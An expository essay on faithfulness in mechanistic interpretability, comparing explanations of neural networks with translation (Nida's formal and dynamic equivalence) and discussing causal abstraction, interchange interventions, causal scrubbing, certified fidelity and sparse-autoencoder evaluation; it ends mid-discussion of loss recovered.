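# What a faithful explanation of a neural network's computation should preserve

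## What does it mean to explain a network faithfully, and why compare it with translating?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets them by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find out what they learn. It produces mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of the internal causal steps by which a network produces its output. Philosophers of science already used the term for accounts of how organised parts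 interact to produce a phenomenon, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers on networks are looking for the same kind of account.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation fits the computation the network performs. Nearly everyone in the field wants faithful explanations, but they disagree about what counts as faithful. Some researchers require an explanation to match the network's inner steps, others require it to match the outputs, and others require only that it help the people who oversee the system. Translators have argued for centuries about what a translation should preserve from the original, and their arguments are useful for testing these positions.

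### From numbers to features and circuits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module carries information from one token's list to another's, and a second module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each list separately. Both modules add their results to the list instead of overwriting it. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

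$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the lists after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the lists once attention has added its share. The result at the top of the stack is therefore the starting list plus everything the layers have written to it, and from this sum the network works out a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one point of this computation for one input.

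Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every activation of every run. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers already have this record and do not count it as understanding. A reader can learn very little from a single number, the activation of one neuron. Neurons are the obvious units to study, but most are hard to label because they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. A researcher could easily label a neuron whose activation was high whenever the text contained the word "blue" and near zero otherwise.

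Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction spread over many neurons, that they take to stand for one concept or property. Barez and colleagues require that the pattern predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the pattern change the behaviour that goes with the concept. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that is said to carry out one behaviour. Its parts may be whole attention modules or single features.

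A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It approximates an activation $h$ as a weighted sum, $h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$, in which the vectors $d_i$ come from a large dictionary and almost all the weights $f_i$ are zero. The SAE learns this dictionary by training on many activations to reconstruct each one accurately from few entries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that someone labels each entry afterwards by looking at the passages on which it is active and writing down what they seem to have in common. A feature's label, such as "Texas", is therefore a person's or another model's conjecture about the vector.

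### Testing an explanation by changing the network

Conjectures of this kind need testing, usually by intervention, which means changing an activation during a run to see what effect that has. Ablation is an intervention that removes a part's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or a value from another input.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first identify the state as Texas. The researchers built a substitute for the model in which 30 million features replace the MLP neurons, and traced which features influenced which. In the trace, "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features led to "Austin".

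Lindsey and colleagues then tested this finding, which so far concerned only the substitute, on the original model. They suppressed groups of features by pushing them below zero, which is harsher than ablation. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features found with a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step, though they also found a shortcut to the answer operating alongside it.

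Interventions can also be less conclusive than they look. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions about months by turning them into sums. For six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts the result to February. When the researchers altered the internal sum, the month changed with it. But they had to enlarge the pattern for the sum to many times its natural size, and the full paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), reports that the method worked well on "Seven months after January" and largely failed on "Three months after January". A change that works only at unnatural strength shows that researchers can alter the output through that part of the network, but it is weaker evidence that the network relies on that part in an ordinary run.

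### Faithful and merely plausible

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg made the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness standard in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), though it is older than their paper. They complained that many researchers measured plausibility and reported it as faithfulness. They imagined a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

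Addition supplies a small real example. Ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and it answers 95. Ask how it got there and it produces a description of the method taught in schools: add the units, carry the 1, add the tens. The researchers behind Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced the computation and found something else. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit, and the two combine. The written explanation is clear and arithmetically correct, and it describes a procedure for which the trace gives no support. Anthropic's suggestion is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do sums without any such guidance. (The trace is itself an explanation, and by Anthropic's own account such traces capture only a fraction of the computation. It has the better claim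 because researchers can test it by intervening.)

Jacovi and Goldberg think that even careful readers cannot catch such errors, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether people work better with the explanations does not help either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

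Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness in the literature, only tests resting on unstated assumptions. One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The addition example counts against this, since a schoolchild who carries the 1 and a network that runs two parallel paths both get 95. Because no explanation will ever be strictly faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through substitute measures that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

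### The computation as a source text

In translation, the source is the original text and the target is the translated text. When we explain a neural network, the source is its computation and the target is the explanation. The translator is the researcher or tool that writes the explanation. The reader is the overseer, the person or body that must judge, correct or approve the system, such as a developer, auditor or regulator.

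Comparing explanation with translation is useful because the readers are in much the same position. Someone who knows no Russian can tell whether an English *Anna Karenina* reads well, but not whether it is accurate. An overseer can likewise judge whether an explanation of a network is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. Translators have had to work out what they owe such readers, and they disagree. Some think a translation should match its source element by element, which the linguist Eugene Nida called formal equivalence. Others think it should have the same relationship to its readers as the source had to its own, which he called dynamic equivalence. Researchers are similarly divided between those who want an explanation to follow a network's steps and those who are satisfied if it has the right effect.

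The comparison breaks down in at least three places. One is that a network has no author who meant something by its activations. Interpreters, who translate speech, rely heavily on the speaker's intention. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026) describes professionals who silently correct slips of the tongue and condense detail to preserve what the speaker wanted to convey, and *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) quotes the maxim that to be faithful to a speaker the interpreter must betray them. Someone explaining a network can't appeal to an intention, so if a circuit computes something foolish, the explanation has to report it rather than correct it.

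A translator, by contrast, cannot delete a word from the *Iliad* and see what Homer would then have written. Lindsey and colleagues did roughly that to a network in the Dallas and Texas example. Explainers of networks therefore have a kind of evidence that translators lack, and a standard of faithfulness that ignored it would give up their main advantage.

The remaining difference is more basic. A translator may doubt what a sentence means but can usually assume it means something, whereas it is unsettled whether activations have meanings at all. Williams and colleagues separate the vehicle of a representation, the internal pattern that does the causal work, from its content, the thing in the world that the pattern is about. Philosophers disagree about what gives a vehicle its content. Some say it is the information the vehicle carries, and others say it is a structural similarity between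 the internal patterns and what they represent. An explanation can therefore be right about vehicles and wrong about contents. An experiment can settle whether raising a pattern makes "Austin" more likely, but establishing that the pattern represents Texas also requires a theory of content.

### Earlier uses of the comparison

Most of this comparison is this report's own argument, though parts of it have precedents. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, uses an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist with no dictionary hears the word "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist cannot be sure whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Demichelis sees the same uncertainty in networks and concludes that complete explanation is impossible. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the philosopher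 David Chalmers, connects the study of networks with "radical interpretation", a programme that grew out of Quine's. Hewitt and colleagues treat interpretability as a problem of communication between humans and machines with different concepts, and liken it to translating the Dutch *gezelligheid* into a language with no word for it. The blogger Milco, who disclaims any expertise in networks, explicitly compares mechanistic interpretation with translation and asks what one cares to preserve.

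*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal version. It counts a function $m$ as interpretable to a user if there is a translation $\tau$ such that translating the function's output always gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user reason from it. In symbols, $\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$ for every input $x$, where $h$ is the user's own reasoning. This condition compares only results, so a user who adds by carrying the 1 would satisfy it for Claude's sums. Faithfulness to inner steps must therefore require more than this condition. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the word "translates" more casually, for a tool that turns activations into text, and acknowledges that the text can be wrong.

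The fullest precedent is Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*. They studied pairs of networks that play cooperative games and learn to send each other lists of numbers. In one game two cars that cannot see each other must cross paths without colliding. "Neuralese" is their name for the private code that results. No one is bilingual in neuralese and English, and no stock of paired sentences exists from which to learn, so they needed another account of what makes a translation correct. Theirs is that two messages mean the same thing if they induce the same beliefs in a listener. Write $\beta(z, x_b)$ for the probabilities that a listener in situation $x_b$ assigns to the speaker's possible situations on receiving message $z$. The score of a translation $z'$ is then

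$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', x_b)\big)\right],$$

the average distance between the two sets of beliefs over the contexts in which the messages occur. It is zero when the beliefs coincide, and the best translation is the phrase with the lowest score.

Andreas and colleagues considered judging a translation by the listener's action rather than belief, but rejected this with an example. One language has a name for each of three shapes; the other has only *few* and *many*, for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape. For a large hexagon, *many* gives the listener the truer belief, but in this game only *few* leads the listener to pull the right lever, so a translator who cared only about the action would have to mislead. They chose belief because they wanted people to understand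 the system as well as work with it, and they proved that this choice sacrifices little reward. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the translation scores no worse than $D$, a listener who acts sensibly on the translated message loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward.

Their experiments support the criterion but don't show that it produces very good translations. In the driving game, a listener read the translated messages and picked which of two situations the sender was in. The listener was correct 57 per cent of the time with translation by belief, 50 per cent with random translations, and 45 per cent with a conventional method that picks the likeliest phrase. Two networks sharing neuralese were correct 85 per cent of the time. The listener was a statistical model of a person, which agreed with real people 77 per cent of the time on this task.

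The method also covers only messages, which have a sender and a receiver who are both dealing with the same road or the same picture. For an activation in a middle layer of a language model, the later layers are at best the receiver, and it is doubtful whether they have beliefs for a translation to match. Even in the games, Andreas and colleagues scored beliefs about where the other car was, and a listener could get all of those right without knowing anything about how the network had computed its message.

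## Should an explanation match the network part by part?

Anyone who wants to know how a network reached its output will want an explanation whose parts correspond to parts of the network. This standard is demanding, as translators know from working to a very similar one.

### Formal equivalence

Nida (1964), in *Principles of Correspondence*, describes formal equivalence as a matching of "sentence to sentence, and concept to concept". Anyone judging such a translation repeatedly compares it with the original to see whether the elements correspond. The clearest case is the gloss translation, which reproduces the form and content of the source as literally as it can while still making sense. Nida gives the example of students of early French literature who cannot read medieval French but need to see how a medieval author built a text. Their English version follows the French closely in syntax,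 idiom and theme, and has many footnotes.

His best example is Romans 16:16, which tells its readers to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A gloss translator translates the phrase literally, though it sounds odd in English, and explains in a footnote that this was a customary greeting in New Testament times.

A translator aiming for formal equivalence renders nouns as nouns and verbs as verbs, keeps sentences whole, preserves the punctuation and does not replace foreign idioms with local ones. Many also aim at concordance, which means using the same English word each time a source word occurs. Concordance helps a reader of Plato follow a key term through Jowett's translation from one argument to the next. But it can also badly obscure the meaning, and Nida thinks parts of the Concordant Version of the New Testament make hardly any sense. Puns and acrostics usually cannot be reproduced,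 so the translator can only point them out in the margin. Nida still considers formal equivalence perfectly valid for some texts and some readers. Linguists seldom want any other kind of translation, and they often number the segments of a text so that they can compare them one by one.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the nearest thing in research on networks to Nida's formal equivalence, though the comparison is this report's own. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the mathematics in *Causal Abstraction*. They note that it is often easy to write down a simple algorithm for a task that a network performs, and they ask when that algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of the network.

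Their answer treats both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. The network $L$ is one such model, with activations as its variables. The proposed explanation $H$ is another, with far fewer variables. Two maps connect them. The map $\tau$ takes a state of $L$ to a state of $H$, so that a researcher can read off from the activations what values the variables of $H$ should have. The map $\omega$ takes an intervention on $H$ to an intervention on $L$, and so specifies what to do to the network in order to set a given variable of $H$. Write $H_i$ for the simple model under an intervention $i$, $L_{\omega(i)}$ for the network under the corresponding intervention, and $\mathrm{Run}$ for all the values that result. Then $H$ is a causal abstraction of $L$ if

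$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_{\omega(i)})\big) = \mathrm{Run}(H_i)$$

for every intervention $i$ that the maps cover. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the simple model. (Geiger and colleagues map interventions from the network to the model, which is the opposite direction, but the idea is the same.) Supplying an input also counts as an intervention here, so the condition includes agreement on ordinary runs.

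A researcher studying a network that adds three numbers, $a+b+c$, thinks that it first adds $a$ and $b$, stores the sum in a hidden unit $u$ (a neuron between input and output), and then adds $c$. The simple model therefore has an intermediate variable $S = a+b$ and an output $Y = S+c$. The map $\tau$ gets the value of $S$ from $u$, and $\omega$ translates "set $S$ to 9" into "set $u$ to 9".

On the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6, as the simple model predicts. But a network that held $b+c$ in $u$ and then added $a$ would give the same output on this and every other input. To tell the two networks apart, the researcher runs the network on a donor input, (4, 5, 7), records the value of $u$, and inserts that value into $u$ during a run on (1, 2, 3). The simple model predicts that $S$ becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If $u$ holds $a+b$, the network outputs 12. If $u$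 holds $b+c$, the inserted value is 5 + 7 = 12, the network adds $a = 1$, and the output is 13.

Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. It always inserts a value that the network produces on some input, which is an advantage over Goodfire's experiment, where the researchers had to enlarge a pattern to many times its natural size. The combination of a donor's $u$ with another input's $c$ may still be new.

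A researcher who performs many such swaps can report how often the prediction comes true. Let $y_L(x, x')$ be the network's output on input $x$ after a swap from donor $x'$, and $y_H(x, x')$ the simple model's output after the corresponding swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which they agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr\big[\,y_L(x, x') = y_H(x, x')\,\big].$$

If donor and input are always the same, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. With different donors, it can be a much stricter test. Suppose the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, and the researcher claims $u$ holds $a+b$ when it really holds $b+c$. The simple model then has an ordinary accuracy of 100 per cent but an interchange intervention accuracy of only 6.7 per cent. It succeeds only on swaps where both formulas happen to give the same number. A high score can still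 mislead if the range of swaps is too narrow. For example, if $a$ and $c$ are equal in every input the researcher tries, the wrong model scores 100 per cent on both measures.

### Causal scrubbing

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present a related test, which followed the first interchange interventions by two years. It evaluates claims about what information is present at each part of a model and how the model combines it. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, any such claim implies that some activations can be exchanged for others without affecting the behaviour. The researchers make these exchanges and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

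The procedure works backwards from the output through every connection in the network. If a connection is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the procedure replaces its activation with one from a random input. If the connection is supposed to carry a certain value, the replacement comes from another input on which that value is the same. In the adding network, with (1, 2, 3) as the input, the procedure might take $u$ from a run on (0, 3, 8), because 0 + 3 = 1 + 2. The output stays at 6 if $u$ holds $a+b$, but if $u$ holds $b+c$, the substituted value is 11 and the output changes to 12.

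Under scrubbing, the hypothesis thus predicts that nothing will change, whereas under an interchange intervention it predicts a particular change. Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the simple model only to choose the substitutes and never intervenes on the model itself. This matters when a hypothesis claims too much. Suppose someone says that $u$ holds $a$ and $b$ as two separate numbers, when it holds only their sum. Scrubbing replaces $u$ with its value on inputs that have the same $a$ and $b$, which is the number already there, so the false claim passes. The claim fails under causal abstraction, because $\tau$ would have to translate $u = 9$ as both (4, 5) and (3, 6). Interchange intervention accuracy would also miss the error, because it compares only outputs and the swap gives 12 under either hypothesis. The full condition for causal abstraction is therefore stricter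 than the accuracy score researchers usually report for it.

Causal scrubbing does well on less awkward cases. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tried it on artificial graphs whose true structure they knew. Scrubbing accurately identified the true hypotheses and measured how wrong the false ones were, though they also warn of limitations.

### Faithful at every step

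In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that an explanation ought to follow the network's steps, a requirement that isn't explicit in either test. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps agree too. An explanation $E$ is explanatorily faithful to a network over some set of inputs to the extent that the activations $s_i$ that $E$ gives for each layer $i$ closely match the network's own activations $x_i$.

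The definition assumes that a network already contains an explanation to be faithful to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network which copes with new inputs has learned some structure from its training data, and that its internal computations amount to an implicit explanation of its answers, which they call the ur-explanation. According to them, the researcher's job is to extract it. Without an ur-explanation, they think, claims about the inside of a network could only be claims about its behaviour.

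But an explanation can match a network's activations and still be wrong about how the network computes its output. For example, a network might compute $a+b+c$ in a single step and also store $a+b$ in a unit that no later part of the network reads. The explanation "this unit holds $a+b$" gives the unit's correct activation on every input, but is wrong as an account of how the network adds. An interchange intervention reveals the mistake, because an output of 6 stays at 6 when we set the unit to 9. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly address this problem by also requiring the explanation's causal structure to be faithful to the network's at each stage. It would be better to build interventions into the definition, as causal abstraction does.

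### How many swaps are enough?

All these tests produce a percentage from a sample of interventions. Researchers tend to watch the percentage as results come in, stop when it looks settled, and search for more failures once they have seen one. Each habit can distort the result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers statistical guarantees that hold despite these habits.

The first step is to define the population the percentage describes by naming both the distribution of inputs and the distribution of interventions. Fidelity is then one minus the average disagreement between network and explanation over that population. If the number of tests is fixed in advance, then by a standard bound $n \ge \ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ tests are enough to estimate the average to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. Estimating it to within five percentage points with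 95 per cent confidence takes 738 tests. The bound does not apply if a researcher checks the results along the way and stops when they look good.

For that Asiaee uses confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a range that is recalculated after every test and that, with probability $1-\delta$, contains the true average at every point of the experiment. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler for each candidate value $m$ of the average. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each test, bets on whether the score $Y_t$ will come out above or below $m$, so that after $n$ tests the capital is

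$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - m)\big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet. If $m$ is the true average the game is fair, and the chance of the capital ever reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. For 95 per cent confidence, the range keeps every value of $m$ against which the gambler has not yet multiplied the stake by 20. Researchers may also sample suspicious interventions more often, provided that they weight the results to make up for it.

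Asiaee tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations were smaller networks that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in the second hidden layer. Each test took two images and, with probability $p$, replaced each retained unit's value for the first image with its value for the second. Asiaee made the same swaps in the original and the smaller network and compared the digits they chose. At $p = 0.1$, the version that kept the 256 units with the most variable activations agreed with the original 99.0 per cent of the time. 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent, though a more conservative confidence sequence needed 1,141. At $p = 0.5$, the same version agreed 68.9 per cent of the time, and none of the twelve versions compared reached 90 per cent.

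The lower figure could understate the explanation's faithfulness, because the harsh swaps mix two images about equally and the network may never be in such a state when it reads a single digit. But the mild swaps are too forgiving. A version that kept 256 units chosen at random scored 95.4 per cent at $p = 0.1$, so a high score from mild swaps alone is weak evidence that an explanation has selected the right units. Asiaee recommends reporting several intervention distributions.

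The same method also works for claims about which parts of a network matter. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Asiaee ran it on corrupted prompts and restored the activations of selected attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention module, from runs on the correct prompts. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4 per cent of the original behaviour on average, and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2 per cent. These scores help locate the source of the behaviour, but they do not test what each head contributes, which a part-by-part explanation must also describe. Asiaee also states that the method's guarantees cover the estimate of a chosen score and cannot show that the proposed simple model captures the right causal structure.

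### Word, sentence or text?

Researchers who want an explanation to match a network part by part have to decide what the parts are. They could choose single units, layers or the steps of an algorithm. Translators have a similar choice when they match a source text. Concordance matches words, ordinary gloss translation also matches sentences, and a translator might instead match only the larger parts of the text.

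Matching unit by unit fails for much the same reason as strict concordance. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is like a word with several senses, and no single label fits it everywhere. Matching groups of neurons is not always better, as a task about shapes illustrates. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results are the same. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand in which one group of four units corresponds to the check on the first pair and another group of four to the check on the second. With three shapes there are only 81 possible inputs, so they could verify that the algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of that network.

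Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that earlier experiments on a network trained on the task found no grouping of units that fitted the algorithm. The algorithm did fit once the researchers rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each variable corresponded to a direction across many units.

The adding network shows how this can happen. Suppose that one unit, $p$, holds $a+b-c$, another, $q$, holds $2c$, and the output is $p+q$. No unit holds $a+b$. Swapping $p$ from the donor (4, 5, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 2 + 6 = 8, but the simple model predicts 12. The sum is spread over the two units, since $p + q/2$ always equals $a+b$. If a researcher sets that combination to 9, the donor's value of $a+b$, and leaves $q$ at 6, then $p$ must be 6 and the output is 6 + 6 = 12, which matches the prediction.

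Geiger, Harding and Icard call a reversible change of variables like this one a "translation", a much narrower sense of the word than Nida's. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of some suitable translation of the network. With earlier methods, researchers had to search for alignments by hand. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, since researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss real causal structure. Researchers can now train a rotation to make interchange interventions succeed, but they still have to propose the algorithm.

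Causal abstraction also lets an explanation drop and merge parts of the network, which a gloss translator may not do with the words of a source. Geiger and colleagues prove that every matching of variables between a network and a simple model breaks down into three operations: dropping some variables, merging several into one, and merging different values of the same variable. The parallel with formal equivalence fails here because a gloss with its footnotes is usually longer than the source, whereas an explanation of a network must be much shorter than the network to be useful.

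Leaving out detail can even make an explanation more accurate. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson implies that it would not have pecked at a scarlet one, which is false. "Because it was red" is less specific but a better account of the cause. So a part-by-part explanation should use parts whose differences affect the behaviour, and these may not be the smallest parts available.

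This counts against a literal reading of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which compares activations at each layer. In the hand-built shape network, the three-step algorithm has no counterpart for the second hidden layer, so a literal reading would rate it less faithful even though it predicts the result of every relevant intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at the level of the algorithm, following the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes from the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs it. But they also want the stages of the explanation to match the layers. These two requirements conflict when an algorithm's steps do not line up with the layers, and matching the algorithm seems more important.

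The commuting condition does not determine which level to use. The network satisfies it as an exact abstraction of itself, but this explains nothing. At the other extreme, a model with only an input and an output variable has no inner parts to match, so it satisfies the condition whenever it gives the right outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision," and add that one must also say how one measures precision. A claim of part-by-part faithfulness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which directions or units in the network correspond to which variables of the explanation, and which parts of the network correspond to nothing.

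### When the match is only approximate

Exact abstraction is rare outside hand-built examples, so Geiger and colleagues define a graded version. It depends on a measure of similarity between states, a distribution over interventions and a statistic that summarises the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is one such measure, and its statistic is the average. Another proposal uses the largest discrepancy over all interventions. Geiger and colleagues suggest that, for safety reasons, some kinds of input might require a perfectly faithful explanation, while a rougher one is enough for others.

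Approximation raises a harder problem than measurement. A network might handle the shape task by the three-step algorithm except on one pair of different shapes, where its internal state is the one that normally goes with identical shapes and it gives the wrong answer. Strictly speaking, it implements a slightly different algorithm that includes this exception. That algorithm fits the network perfectly, so we need a reason not to give it as the explanation.

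Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the less accurate algorithm may still explain more because it is simpler, and simpler algorithms may better predict what a system will do next. If a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, the simple algorithm also describes the behaviour that those corrections move the network towards. Their most interesting reason is that we can say the network misrepresents the two shapes as identical only by comparing it with the algorithm that gets them right. The network makes no mistake relative to the algorithm that includes the exception. Many philosophers think that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent, so anyone who wants to talk about what activations mean must sometimes prefer an abstraction that fits slightly worse.

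The reply is persuasive up to a point, but it is risky for an overseer, who may care more about the exception than the rule. Following Nida's gloss translator, the explanation can give the simple algorithm as its text and record the failing pair in a footnote. The reader then learns how the network generally works and where it does not work that way, and can still call the exception an error. This only works if researchers report which interventions failed, as well as an overall score such as 95 per cent. If the exceptions take longer to describe than the algorithm, the researcher should probably look for another algorithm.

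Geiger, Harding and Icard also face the objection that their account is too permissive, because they leave open which translations to allow. Most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations. That may be too narrow, since small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols stored them in a non-linear way. But if any translation is allowed, almost any network that solves a task provably implements every algorithm for it. In one small circuit for the shape task, for example, one part checks the first pair, and a second part works out the final answer directly from all four shapes. The output copies the second part and ignores the first, and no part checks the second pair separately. Yet under one translation, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. To "set" the result of the first check under that translation, a researcher has to replace the rule by which the second part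 computes its answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept even this as implementation in a minimal sense, because a researcher can learn from the translation how to control the circuit. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. They find it hard to see what more one could ask for than a causal abstraction when explaining a single fixed system whose behaviour is fully specified. In practice, though, people observe only a small sample of what a network does and want to know how it will behave on new inputs or after more training. They therefore propose also testing whether the explanation predicts behaviour beyond the cases used to find it.

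Their example is a child who solves the shape task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If the child follows the three-step algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also solve the task with arrows. A failure would suggest that the original account was too general. Researchers can test networks the same way. In one experiment that the paper cites, a language model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the experimenters then changed the currency to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Knowing where the model held the relevant causal variables helped them predict whether it would answer the new versions correctly, in cases where other prediction methods could fail. They had used only linear translations. A more contrived translation could have matched the original examples just as well, but they would have had little reason to expect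 it to work with the new currencies.

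## Is it enough that the explanation has the same effect?

Dynamic equivalence in translation rests on what Nida calls the principle of equivalent effect, which is that a translation should affect its readers much as the original affected its first readers. In J. B. Phillips's English New Testament, Paul tells the Romans to "give one another a hearty handshake all around" instead of a "holy kiss", and Nida thinks this quite natural. The handshake doesn't match the Greek, but English readers can take it as an ordinary warm greeting, much as the first Christians took the kiss. Similarly, for people who have never seen snow, "white as snow" may become "white as egret feathers".

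The principle has limits, because Nida also requires the translation to reflect the meaning and intent of the source. When Jesus rides into Jerusalem, his disciples spread branches on the road in front of him. In many parts of West Africa, people carefully clear a chief's path, and throwing a branch onto it is a serious insult. A translator who cared only about effect would have the disciples sweep the road, but Nida would keep the branches in the text and explain them in a footnote.

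Researchers who test explanations of networks by their effects do not appeal to Nida, but they also have to decide who the reader is. It could be the rest of the network or the overseer. The later layers take an activation as input, so a researcher can replace it with the explanation's version and check whether those layers behave as before. For the overseer, the parallel with Nida is weaker because no person read the original activation, so there is no earlier human response to reproduce. Researchers instead ask whether the explanation leads people to predict the network's behavior correctly.

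### When the reader is the rest of the network

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation is never exact. To find out whether the errors matter, researchers replace the activation with the reconstruction and run the network's later layers on it. (An interchange intervention instead uses an activation from another input.) They then compare the network's loss with and without the replacement. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2.0}$, or about 13.5 per cent.

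The usual score is loss recovered. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, defines it in a form equivalent to

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 6.0 with the activation ablated and 2.2 with the SAE's rewrite. Ablation added 4.0 to the loss, and the rewrite avoids 3.8 of that, so the score is 3.8/4.0, or 95 per cent.

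This sounds better than it is, because the score depends on how much damage the ablation does. If ablation had raised the loss to 10.0, the same rewrite would have scored 97.5 per cent. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues met this problem in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), when they trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Five-sixths of the way through the network, they replaced the whole list of numbers for each token with the SAE's rewrite. That list carries everything the earlier layers have passed on, so setting it to zero ruins the predictions, and even a poor rewrite looks good by comparison.

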